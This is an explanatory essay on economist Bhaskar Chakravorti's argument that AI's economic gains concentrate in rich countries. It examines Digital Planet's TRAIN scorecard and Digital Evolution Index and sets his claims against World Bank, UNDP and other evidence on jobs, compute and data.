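# Bhaskar Chakravorti on AI's uneven economic gains between rich countries and the Global South

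## Chakravorti, Digital Planet and the AI divide today

Bhaskar Chakravorti is an economist and the dean of global business at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He also chairs Digital Planet, a research programme at the school that studies how digital technologies affect lives and livelihoods in 125 countries. Since 2023 much of his work has examined who gains from artificial intelligence and who does not.

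Chakravorti argues that the gains from AI collect in a few countries and a few companies. Much of the Global South, meaning the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, lacks the computing power, data, skills and connections to share in them. In *How Companies Can Mitigate the Harms of AI-Driven Inequality*, Chakravorti (2025) used the term "artificial inequality" for the way AI worsens a society's existing inequities by concentrating opportunities and outcomes in narrow groups. He traces it through six divides that often reinforce one another. He still thinks poor countries could benefit greatly from cheap tools that each do one local job, and much of his complaint is that the money is going elsewhere.

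### His post, his funders and his readers

Chakravorti came to the subject from economic theory and consulting. He earned a doctorate at the University of Rochester, worked as a game theorist at Bellcore, a telephone-industry laboratory with roots in Bell Labs, and later became a partner at McKinsey. The Fletcher School's profile *Bhaskar Chakravorti* credits him with the idea of "small AI" and with the Digital Evolution Index, which Digital Planet first issued in 2014 and which now compares 125 economies. In much of their work, the programme's researchers combine many indicators into a score and rank countries, cities or occupations. They have also studied what AI can do for smallholder farmers in Africa, who typically work a hectare or two.

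According to the Fletcher School, the foundations that fund Chakravorti's research include Gates, Rockefeller, Omidyar Network and Mastercard, and the companies include Microsoft, Mastercard, Western Union and VIA Science. VIA Science also produces the Digital Evolution Index with Digital Planet. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth funded the African farming study, and Chakravorti has served as a senior adviser to the centre, according to Mastercard's biography of him.

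Microsoft, Mastercard and Western Union all have reason to welcome the conclusion that technology, suitably adapted, helps the poor. Microsoft sells AI, and the other two earn fees when more people pay and send money electronically, though these ties don't make the findings wrong. Chakravorti is also a consultant to the World Bank, which now promotes small AI under that name, so the Bank's agreement with him is weaker confirmation than it looks.

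He writes mainly for company leaders, in *Harvard Business Review*, and for readers who follow government and diplomacy, in *Foreign Policy*. In his 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, he expects governments to do little, since the Trump administration was about to deregulate and even the European Union was signalling a shift towards "action" and "opportunity". He then tells executives what they can do themselves with better tools, outside partners and attention to what customers want. He treats inequality as a business risk and picks many of his examples to show that ignoring it costs money. In *Foreign Policy* he writes about national strategy and public policy. In one autumn 2025 piece there, he accused the White House of running an AI plan with contradictory policies that might be helping Chinese AI. He also writes columns for *The Indian Express* and, lately, many for *Fortune*.

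### How the argument developed

This work began in 2023 with the TRAIN scorecard, Digital Planet's ranking of 25 leading AI countries. The farming study followed in 2024 and shifted the focus from which countries lead in AI to what AI might do for poorer people. The *Harvard Business Review* article on artificial inequality, published on 8 May 2025, brought the separate concerns together.

In *How to Make AI More Useful*, an October 2025 article in *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2025) wrote that "big AI" looked ready for a crash. He meant the large general-purpose models that need enormous amounts of data, compute and money, and he argued that it was time to shift to small AI for farming, health, schooling and finance in the developing world. The crash had not arrived by June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for share offerings at valuations near a trillion dollars. That month,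 Digital Planet (2026) summarised a *Fortune* piece in which he argued that the builders of frontier AI serve the top 15 percent of the global market, and that steadier business lay in unglamorous work such as credit scoring for mobile-wallet users in India, Brazil and Kenya.

Most of his 2026 writing, however, is about jobs in the United States. In *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, the Fletcher School announced an estimate that AI would put about 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. The researchers left out any jobs that AI might create because they lacked good data. Chakravorti presented the estimate to a wider public in a *Financial Times* column, *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, where he predicted a political backlash from laid-off programmers, writers and analysts in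 prosperous suburbs. By August, he was arguing in *Foreign Policy* for training workers before AI reaches their jobs and for some way of sharing the productivity gains (Digital Planet, 2026).

Chakravorti's focus here moves to the United States, but he is still asking who gains and who loses from AI. The American index complicates the picture because the workers most at risk are well paid, while the safest are among the worst paid.

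In his most recent article, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) returned to people outside the AI boom. He complained that the company's prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but leaves out the harm it could do to everyone else. He drew on a register of 103 AI risks that he has assembled with the charity Oxfam. One of his examples is a Kenyan content moderator whose job was to label toxic material, which shows that some poor countries already take part in the AI industry by doing some of its least pleasant work.

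### What a country needs in order to gain

Four things come up again and again in this literature.

- Compute is the chips, data centres and electric power that developers need to train AI models and then to run them for users.
- Data is the text, images and records from which a model learns. For a farmer in Senegal that means pictures of Senegalese crops and sentences in Wolof, which are much scarcer than pictures and sentences from rich countries.
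- Skills cover the engineers who build or adapt a system, and also the nurse, teacher or clerk who has to use it and notice when it is wrong.
- Connectivity means a working signal, a device that can use it and a price people can pay.

Economists would call these four factors complements because each is worth more when the others are present. A farmer who wants to identify a plant disease from a photograph can't reach a model without a signal, even if the model runs in an excellent data centre abroad. If she has a signal, a model that was never trained on the local strain may still name the wrong disease. Even with better data, she has to be able to read the advice, judge it and act on it. A government that spends its whole budget on one factor may therefore gain very little. The World Bank makes the same point when it describes the gap as a problem of the whole ecosystem. Most AI tools, it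 observes, depend on reliable electricity, fast internet and large proprietary datasets, and much of the developing world has none of these.

Compute and connectivity both depend on electricity. Training a frontier model can take thousands of megawatt-hours, according to United Nations University's *Small AI, Big Results*, and on a weak grid, power used by a data centre is power taken from clinics, schools and households. Weak grids also put investors off. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, uses a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and finds that how quickly the centre starts running matters more than any other outside factor considered. Each year of delay costs a typical American project about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas,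 in thirteen months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying the land to start operating a smaller site in Mumbai.

The same model has a harsher implication for poor countries. Cheap land and labour, which drew factories to them, give them little advantage here because chips and other computing equipment make up the large majority of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

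But a country doesn't have to own all four. A firm in Nairobi can rent compute in Europe, and developers can shrink some models until they run on a phone. United Nations University describes an app called Nuru that diagnoses diseased leaves in Kenya without a continuous internet connection. At least for a country that wants to use AI rather than build it, compute is probably the easiest of the four to get from abroad, and local data and skills are harder to import.

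### The figures on access, use and compute

The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (April 2026) reported that 2.2 billion people remain offline and that less than one percent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries. The Bank's "low-income" category covers only the poorest two dozen or so countries, which have under a tenth of the world's people, and excludes India, Kenya and Brazil. The ChatGPT figure is strikingly low even for that share of the population, but it doesn't describe the Global South as a whole.

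By early 2025, according to the World Bank, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries were using generative AI, which produces text and images on request, compared with less than one percent in low-income countries. Both figures count only people who are already online, so something besides the lack of a connection must be keeping use down. Cost, language, cheap handsets and a lack of obvious uses are all possible reasons. The gap is wider still among whole populations. *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, puts internet access in low-income countries at 27 percent, a figure from about 2024. Combining the two figures gives fewer than three generative AI users per thousand people in those countries.

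Daniel Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, notes that the gap appeared to shrink for ChatGPT between 2024 and 2025 but to grow in Microsoft's more recent data. He also warns against reading too much into national averages. Claude users in countries with low adoption are more likely than others to be programming, which suggests they aren't typical residents. His explanation is that early adopters in poor countries are mostly well-off people who live and work much as people in rich countries do. If he is right, national adoption could rise while almost no poor people use AI. AI companies don't yet publish the breakdowns by handset, language and rural location that would settle the question.

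Computing power is distributed more unevenly than AI use. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than one percent of its data-centre infrastructure, according to an undated post by United Nations University. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The European Union had less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute that year, and Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The data-centre and AI-cluster figures aren't exactly comparable, since an ordinary data centre may contain no AI chips and the cluster estimates rely on what companies and governments disclose.

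The American share also shows that wealth alone does not determine where compute is located. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, but their citizens use AI that runs on machines in other countries. Compute figures are better evidence of who controls AI and earns from selling it than of who benefits from using it, for which usage figures are better. Chakravorti's claim covers both, and a country could have little control over AI or income from selling it and still benefit reasonably well from using it.

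### Why economists ask about catch-up

This debate is part of an older question about whether poor countries are closing the income gap with rich ones. Catch-up growth strengthened from the late 1980s, and since 2000 poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones, which economists call absolute convergence. The usual explanation is that a poorer country can adopt machines and methods that others have already paid to invent. It can also move workers from farms to export factories, where each produces more.

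Convergence depends on poor countries growing faster than rich ones, so AI could slow it without making anyone poorer. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income per head that grows two percentage points faster each year would catch up in about 115 years. If AI added one point to the rich country's annual growth and nothing to the poor one's, catching up would take about 230 years.

The Center for Global Development gives three reasons to fear that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Richer countries have the infrastructure, investment and data to put AI to work sooner. Poorer countries have thinner safety nets and less public money for retraining, so the same disruption would hurt them more. Their routes to growth are also at risk, because export manufacturing already employs fewer people than it once did, and the call centres and IT services that India and the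 Philippines built up as an alternative consist largely of tasks that AI can take on.

*AI in a Fragmenting World*, a paper hosted by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, adds trade and politics to the list. It starts from the fact that only a few economies do frontier AI research, so the rest must benefit by supplying parts of the industry or adopting what it makes. Both depend on open borders for goods, data and investment. As governments restrict these flows, AI spreads more slowly, although countries that keep ties with several blocs may do better than most. Digital Planet made this fragmentation the theme of its 2026 Digital Evolution Index.

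AI complicates the theory that poorer countries tend to catch up with rich ones. People can copy a finished model across the world in an afternoon, faster than any earlier technology could spread, which ought to help poorer countries. But the models keep improving, and the firms and workers best placed to use each new one are mostly in countries that are already rich.

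## How Digital Planet ranks countries in AI

Digital Planet published the TRAIN scorecard in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Chakravorti, Bhalla and Chaturvedi presented it in *Charting the Emerging Geography of AI* (2023), a *Harvard Business Review* article. Ravi Shankar Chaturvedi is Digital Planet's managing director, and Ajay Bhalla was then a senior executive at Mastercard.

Chakravorti and his coauthors argue that location matters in AI, even though models cross borders easily and American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. Their reasons are that AI development benefits from scale and that many of its inputs are concentrated in a few places and hard to move.

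Chakravorti, Bhalla and Chaturvedi stress data more than any other input. In *Which Countries Are Leading the Data Economy* (2019), they had already proposed ranking countries by "gross data product", a play on GDP, using four measures: how much broadband a country consumes, how many people are online, how open the data is to outside users, and how much broadband each person consumes. Their TRAIN scorecard updates that work and adds money, talent and research.

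### From 45 indicators to one score

Digital Planet's *The Emerging Geography of AI* groups 45 indicators into 12 clusters, and those clusters into four drivers.

| Driver | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Data | Total broadband use; broadband use per internet user |
| Rules | Open public data; data governance policies; data flows across borders |
| Capital | AI talent; investment; diversity of the talent; development of the digital economy |
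| Innovation | AI patent applications; citations of leading AI papers; number of AI publications |

The indicators are measured in different units, such as patents and gigabytes, so the researchers first put them on a common scale. For each indicator, they work out how many standard deviations a country is above or below the average, multiply that number by 15 and add 50. A country one standard deviation above the average therefore gets 65. They then combine the indicators, giving more weight to those that have better data and those that are more central to their cluster. The four drivers count equally toward the final score.

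Suppose a country scores 65 on data, 35 on rules and 50 on both capital and innovation. The last step averages these scores, giving the country (65 + 35 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 50 overall, the same as a country that is average at everything. Its plentiful data offsets its restrictive rules in this calculation, yet the two surely depend on each other, since a developer gains nothing from plentiful data they can't access.

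Das Gupta's report for the newspaper *Business Standard*, *India 15th in top 25 AI nations but has 'greatest upward potential'*, lists the United States first, followed by China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany. India was 15th, ahead of countries including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico. Chakravorti said India had the world's largest pool of mobile data but acknowledged that access to its data was low, particularly across borders.

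### Data that grows quickly and stays at home

Digital Planet's main finding for the Global South was that the fastest-growing pools of data, such as those in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Nigeria, were also the least accessible. The researchers measured growth as a compound annual rate from 2017 to 2022, which favours countries that start with little data. A pool that quadruples in five years grows by about 32 percent a year, whatever its starting size. India's pool was already big, though, and only Indonesia's grew faster.

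This matters to the researchers because generative AI needs huge and varied datasets, and the new data pools cover people whom older datasets largely miss. They expected changes in access to affect countries' rankings more than any other driver in the near to medium term. They also argue that the leading countries will influence which uses of AI come first, whose data trains the models and whose biases persist. Chakravorti told Das Gupta that India had the "greatest upward potential" of the countries studied, provided it opened its data responsibly, improved technical education and wrote sensible safety rules.

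The finding depends on the judgement that openness benefits the country that practises it. In 2019, Chakravorti and colleagues stated this as their position. Their example was fraud detection, where a system with payment data from many countries learns to spot suspicious payments more reliably. The example is fair, but a global card company such as Mastercard has an obvious interest in it.

They conceded that a country might gain for a while by keeping its data within its borders. China, their main example, lets public agencies and private companies share data with each other but lets little of it leave the country, which helps Chinese developers train algorithms inside a "walled garden". They called this advantage temporary, but China still came second on their scorecard four years later.

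Governments also restrict access to data to protect privacy and keep bargaining power. Chakravorti himself wanted India to guard against the use of AI for surveillance, and a government that gives its data away has less to offer in return for data centres, jobs or cheap access to models. To benefit from keeping data at home, a country does need developers who can use it. India, whose pool of AI talent Chakravorti ranked third in the world, has a much better chance of this than Nigeria. But if Nigeria opened its data tomorrow, its score for rules would rise even though the companies most ready to exploit the data would probably be American or Chinese.

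### How far to trust the ranking

The scorecard covers only countries that Digital Planet already counted as leading creators of AI, so it can't describe the Global South as a whole. Because each score is relative to that group, a country in the bottom half may still be well ahead of most of the world. *Preparing to seize AI opportunities* (2025), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, ranks 170 countries, most of them developing, on readiness for AI and other frontier technologies. India is 36th there, a better relative position than its 15th out of 25 on the scorecard.

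Broadband use is a rough measure of how much useful data a country has. Streaming films for an evening uses far more bandwidth than sending a year of a clinic's typed patient notes, yet the notes may be more useful to someone building a medical tool. Foreign platforms also hold the records of much of what people do online, so a country's own developers may never have had access to its "pool" of data.

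The researchers count compute as part of the development of the digital economy, one of four clusters under the capital driver. If the clusters within each driver counted equally, that cluster would make up a sixteenth of the final score, and compute only part of that, while total broadband use alone would make up an eighth. These weights look badly out of proportion given that low-income countries hold less than 0.1 percent of the data-centre capacity that companies rent out, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). This gives some support to the criticism that Chakravorti neglects compute.

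Digital Planet calls its equal weighting of the four drivers a hypothesis. Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) instead combines 42 indicators for 36 countries using weights chosen by a panel of experts. On that tool India rose from seventh for 2023 to third for 2024, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, but it scored 21.59 against 78.60 for the United States. The expert-weighted ranking has also changed between editions. The 2024 paper put the United Kingdom third for 2023, whereas Outlook Business, reporting on the later edition, has it sixth for the same year, so Stanford seems to have recalculated.

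Such disagreement is normal. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI*, compared five leading indexes of countries' AI capacity or readiness and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. When he added two indexes of AI governance and responsibility, the average dropped to 0.33. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart. Some of that gap arises because one index covers 36 countries and another 183, but the American ranks on the same indexes differed by only four places. He also argues that such indexes undervalue developing countries because they count patents and official strategies but not informal businesses that use AI. The TRAIN scorecard wasn't in his sample, but its innovation driver consists entirely of patents and papers.

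The ranking is also dated. All its data predate 2024, and its figures for growth in data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It now best describes where countries stood at the start of the generative AI boom.

### Counting the companies

Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) are economists linked to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *The geography of AI firms*, they took a more direct approach and counted the companies that produce AI. They started with a commercial database of firms, used a language model to separate those that make AI products from those that only use them, and checked the results by hand. They kept only firms worth more than $500 million, which left 1,246 firms in 32 economies. Nearly 700 were in the United States and about 250 in China. The euro area had 59, Israel 42, the United Kingdom 40, and India and Canada 22 each.

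The count has the same top two as the TRAIN scorecard but shows much more clearly how far behind the other countries are. The United Kingdom is one place behind China on the scorecard but has about a sixth as many large AI firms. India does better in the count than on the scorecard, roughly level with Japan and Canada, though its 22 firms are under 2 percent of the total. Some of those firms are an awkward fit. Rishabh and Shreeti put Wipro and HCL, two big Indian IT services companies, under cloud infrastructure but acknowledge that their business is closer to consulting.

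The $500 million threshold also excludes the kind of company Chakravorti hopes to see more of. A Nairobi start-up that sells crop advice by text message, for example, wouldn't appear. Still, the study is good evidence of where the large profits from selling AI are likely to go.

Rishabh and Shreeti also found that having more AI firms goes along with a larger economy, more spending on research and more venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. Their regressions on firm location don't include a measure of data, so they don't show whether data deserves a quarter of the score. The venture capital result is discouraging for poor countries, since high-income countries receive 91 percent of that money with 17 percent of the world's people, according to the World Bank. These are correlations, though, and AI firms may attract venture capital as much as the reverse.

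### The wider digital index

For countries outside the leading 25, Digital Planet's main instrument is the Digital Evolution Index, which measures digital development in general. Chakravorti, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Evolution Index 2025*, used 184 indicators for every year from 2008 to 2023. They grouped these under supply (networks, payment systems and transport), demand (people's devices, skills and willingness to use them), institutions, and innovation. Each economy gets one score for its present state and another for momentum, meaning its average growth since 2008. The two scores sort economies into four zones:

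- Stand Out economies are advanced and still moving quickly.
- Stall Out economies are advanced but slower.
- Break Out economies are less advanced and moving quickly.
- Watch Out economies are behind on both.

India is in the Break Out group, ranking 70th for state and eighth for momentum. A country can evidently be a considerable AI power even if its people are, on average, poorly served online. Nigeria ranked 109th for state, and Angola ranked last.

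The researchers found that digital growth had slowed. The average annual rate across all the economies fell from 4.3 percent in 2016–2019 to 2.4 percent in 2020–2023, despite many claims that the pandemic was speeding it up. The rate fell by 1.4 percentage points in high-income countries and 4.3 points in low-income ones. Poorer countries usually grow faster on this index, so their rate had more room to fall. They are catching up more slowly than before, but the figures don't show that they now grow more slowly than rich countries. Within low-income countries, the researchers' measure of how close the poorest 40 percent come to matching everyone else in digital life rose slowly, from 27.1 to 31.7 percent in a decade.

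In the 2025 edition, Chakravorti and colleagues also warned of a potential "winner-takes-most, if not all" relationship between AI and digital development. As evidence, they removed the AI indicators from the index and ranked the economies again. China fell seven places, Israel six and Canada four. The United States, Singapore and Qatar dropped from Stand Out to Stall Out. Singapore and Qatar had ranked 60th and 56th for momentum, so a small change was enough to move them into the slower half. The American drop is more striking because the United States had ranked third.

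The recalculation shows that AI now supplies a good part of the leaders' scores. It doesn't test whether a lead in AI helps a country pull further ahead later, as a winner-takes-most pattern requires. The warning of such a pattern may well prove right, but so far it is a forecast. A better test would take countries with similar digital scores but different strength in AI and see which grew faster afterwards. The argument also risks being circular, because the team went looking for AI indicators for this edition, as its head of operations explained in The Fletcher School's *Digital Evolution Index focuses on inclusion, geopolitics, AI*, and the United States took first place for the first time in the same edition. The team does have other evidence that the race is speeding up at the top. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI and data centres in 2025,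 against $230 billion of total capital spending the year before.

Digital Planet's *Digital Evolution Index 2026* (2026) lists the same six headline findings as the year before, including the slowdown and the way AI strengthens countries that are already ahead. The emphasis has shifted slightly towards compute. According to Digital Planet's summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article about the new edition, Chakravorti named computing capacity among the forces that now shape digital progress as much as markets and technology do.

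Comparing ranks between the two editions can be misleading. BusinessWorld's *Philippines' digital evolution ranking improves* (2026) reported that the Philippines had risen one place to 74th for state and six places to 42nd for momentum. The 2025 edition ranked the country 77th and 53rd, which would make the gains three and eleven places. Digital Planet has probably recalculated the older scores, so a government that compares the two published tables could mistake the effect of a revision for progress.

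## His argument that AI widens inequality between and within countries

In his May 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article on artificial inequality, Chakravorti asked whether the leading countries' advantage in AI leaves anyone else worse off, which a ranking of countries can't show. His definition of artificial inequality covers opportunities as well as outcomes, so a village where nobody can use a medical chatbot would count even if its incomes held steady.

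Chakravorti splits the problem into six divides.

| Divide | His claim | Evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models learn the gaps and prejudices in their training data | Chicago mortgage lenders using algorithms were 150 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones |
| Income | Workers whom AI helps will earn more, and those it can replace will earn less | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide |
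| Usage | People who use AI will cope better with the changes it brings | Richer and better-educated Americans are more likely to use it |
| Global | Rich countries will get most of the gains | IMF estimates of job exposure are highest in rich countries |
| Industry | A handful of companies dominate AI and buy from one another | Meta buys cloud services from Amazon, and the major developers use Nvidia's best chips |
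| Energy | AI will add to energy poverty | Forecasts had data centres using 35 to 128 percent more energy by 2026, while over a billion people lack affordable energy |

In a podcast, the Harvard Center for International Development's *Algorithms and Inequality*, he calls the last three geography, production and sustainability.

He illustrates how the divides reinforce one another with the example of a person who is more likely to suffer from biased data, less likely to benefit from AI tools and harder hit by energy costs. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often the same people face several of these disadvantages or whether one leads to another.

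The World Bank's flagship *World Development Report 2026*, for which Chakravorti sat on the academic advisory committee, gives the idea better support. Even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, and a company that fixed this might never recover the cost. People who get poor answers have less reason to use the models, so developers collect less data and have even less reason to improve them.

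### Job exposure and who gains

Chakravorti's argument about countries has three steps.

1. The IMF estimates that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in high-income countries, 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in low-income countries.
2. AI will raise growth and productivity, and each country will gain in proportion to its exposure.
3. Rich countries will therefore gain most, and the gap between them and poor countries may grow.

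The ranking of countries by exposure to AI is fairly reliable. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* describes a study of 25 countries, with 3.5 billion people in total, that also found less exposure in low-income ones.

It is much less clear that gains follow exposure, because exposure includes the jobs that AI would destroy. A country with many bookkeepers and translators would have a very high exposure score but might fare badly. When discussing the income divide, Chakravorti recognises that some exposed workers will gain and others will lose, but he doesn't apply this distinction to countries.

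The World Bank does. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It could make workers noticeably more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in rich ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Developing countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every job it could automate, while rich countries have 1.3. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, concludes in the foreword to the main report that developing economies have more to gain from AI than richer ones and less to fear. (He puts the share of rich-country jobs open to automation at more than a third, but that is roughly the total for both kinds of exposure.)

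Low exposure can also hide large benefits, because the measure counts only existing jobs. A district without a radiologist has no such job for AI to affect, but software that reads scans could be worth more there than in Boston.

"Less to fear" is better supported than "more to gain". In the same report, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of that difference to wider adoption in the advanced economies. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but exposure is only three times as high, so the kinds of jobs people do can't explain most of the gap.

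In the Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Both gain, but the developing countries' lead in total growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they catch up less than half as fast. Their lead in growth per person would be smaller still, because population grows faster in most developing countries. In the least optimistic scenario, growth in advanced economies rises only to 1.3 percent, and AI has little effect. The scenarios differ so much that the direction of the change is more informative than its estimated size.

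The Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries, so Chakravorti seems right about the direction. But he seems to put too much weight on exposure as the cause. The cause matters in practice because a country can't quickly change what most of its people do for a living, while use of a new tool can spread in a few years. In the Bank's fastest scenarios for 2035, exposure in developing countries rises about fourfold and adoption about twentyfold.

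AI may also put pressure on some workers before it helps others. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank examined 135 countries with around two-thirds of the world's employment, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026). They found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online and may feel the pressure fairly soon. Workers whom AI could help often lack a reliable connection, so their gains come later, Dawn reported separately. Their study was background for the Bank's flagship report and is much gloomier than Gill's foreword.

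Estimates for generative AI also miss much of what robots might do in factories. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that automation could eliminate as many as 60 percent of the jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. That figure is an upper bound, and 2030 is close, but garment work matters far more to Bangladesh than office software does.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more pessimistic than the World Bank. The title of its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) refers to the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. UNDP describes a "capability gap" in countries' ability to benefit from AI and a "vulnerability gap" in how badly it could hurt them. Its evidence for the capability gap is strong. Six Asia-Pacific economies together have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms, while about a quarter of the region's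 people are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation.

The evidence that AI will disrupt poor countries more than rich ones is weaker. UNDP reports that 4.7 percent of women's jobs in one sample had high exposure to automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's, and that young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations, but these findings compare groups of workers rather than countries. Poorer countries' thin safety nets are a better reason to worry. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, for example, have set themselves up as regional exporters of services, and youth unemployment exceeds 25 percent in some countries in the region.

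### What has happened to call centres

Few jobs in poor countries are at risk from AI, but some of them contribute disproportionately to growth. According to the World Bank, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for 2 percent of Kenya's jobs but 19 percent of its growth between 2006 and 2019. In South Asia, generative AI has already cut monthly listings by about 20 percent for the white-collar jobs it can most easily replace.

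Call centres are a good place to test the competing predictions, and so far they have held up better than the pessimists expected.

According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, employment in the sector in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, while big American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. The World Bank puts Philippine outsourcing at only about 1.3 million workers, so the industry's size is uncertain.

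Economists have suggested that if AI lets each agent handle more calls, the service becomes cheaper and companies may buy more of it, which could explain the growth. AI can also make it easier to hire across a language barrier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the recent data might reflect this effect. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent.

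But most of the period from 2016 to 2025 came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the Philippine total is weak evidence of AI's effect since then. Some of the growth may also be work that moved from rich countries. If a company closes a call centre in Ohio and sends half the work to Manila, the Philippines gains jobs even though the worldwide total falls.

The wider evidence on outsourcing is also mixed. The World Bank cites studies that found gains, losses and no measurable effect. It also cites a large freelance platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. In South Asia, the slowdown in hiring after ChatGPT's release was sharper at internationally connected firms than at local ones. So far, AI looks more like a threat to future growth in service exports than the cause of a collapse.

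### The industry divide and control of compute

On the industry divide, Chakravorti argues that the leading AI companies keep newcomers out by buying one another's products and striking exclusive deals. Investment then goes to whatever is most profitable for those companies, and everyone else feels locked in to suppliers that can dictate prices and terms.

The concentration extends beyond his examples. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), an analysis for the research group TRENDS, estimates that Nvidia has 88 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over 60 percent of the cloud market. Five American companies plan to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects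 in 2026, which is more than the World Bank's figure for Argentina's annual output.

Whether this widens inequality depends on what buyers pay and what suppliers earn. Buyers have benefited so far, as the price of output as good as the first ChatGPT's fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. That drop is hard to reconcile with companies dictating prices. But access may become harder, because the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to World Bank figures.

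His case is stronger on the supply side. Low- and middle-income countries provide about a third of the world's exports of goods used in AI, but China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand lead that trade, and the most profitable stages, such as chip design, take place elsewhere. At the bottom of the supply chain, Kenyan workers who labelled training data for frontier models earned as little as $1.32 to $2 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

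Chakravorti argues that American policy adds to the problem by limiting access to advanced chips in many parts of the world. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 best fits this criticism. It sorted countries into three groups and placed most of the world in the middle one, with strict licensing and a cap on computing power for each country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, the month Chakravorti's article appeared, and began negotiating with countries individually. Ereli notes that Washington still treats access to chips as something it can grant or withhold, and that several Gulf states gained access through deals tied to investment and security. He� adds that in the poorest countries, regulation matters less than unreliable electricity, poor connections and a lack of money and technical staff.

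Ereli's main criticism is that most writing on AI inequality, including Chakravorti's, the UNDP's and the IMF's, focuses on access, bias and regulation and overlooks compute. People in a country may use AI every day while their government has no say over how companies build it, what terms they sell it on or whether another government can cut it off. Ereli therefore wants to ask who can produce AI instead of who can use it.

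It is unfair to say that Chakravorti leaves out compute. He mentions the chip limits under his global divide, reliance on Nvidia and a few cloud companies under his industry divide, and the power that data centres consume under his energy divide. But he treats compute mainly as a problem of cost and choice for company buyers, and advises them to look for cheaper or more open suppliers. A firm in Lagos that switches from an American model to a Chinese or French one may still run it on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud, so it has more choice of models but no more control over the machines. The TRAIN scorecard gives compute little weight, which suggests the same oversight.

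Ereli's hierarchy describes power better than income. It places the European Union and the United Kingdom in the same dependent middle tier as India, although Europeans are far richer than Indians and use AI much more. A farmer or a nurse is affected more by whether a useful tool exists and works than by who owns the chips, at least until someone cuts off the supply.

### Inequality inside countries

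Chakravorti's evidence on inequality within countries is mostly American. His mortgage figures come from Chicago and from Waco, Texas, where lenders were 200 percent more likely to reject Latino applicants. He doesn't compare these lenders with lenders that didn't use algorithms. The figures therefore show unequal treatment but not how much of it AI added, and under his definition, AI must make things worse.

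Examples from elsewhere suggest that biased data is at least as serious a problem in poorer countries. The World Bank describes a British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients that was far less accurate on data from Vietnam. It also describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests because it reflected the habits of doctors in rich countries.

His evidence for a divide in AI use is also entirely American. In the United States, people with more education and income are more likely to trust and use AI, and use clusters in a few "superstar" cities. The Bank found a similar pattern, at least among businesses, in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, where on average 17 percent of small firms used an AI chatbot, compared with 27 percent of larger ones. The American figures were 24 and 51 percent, so the gap was wider in the richer country.

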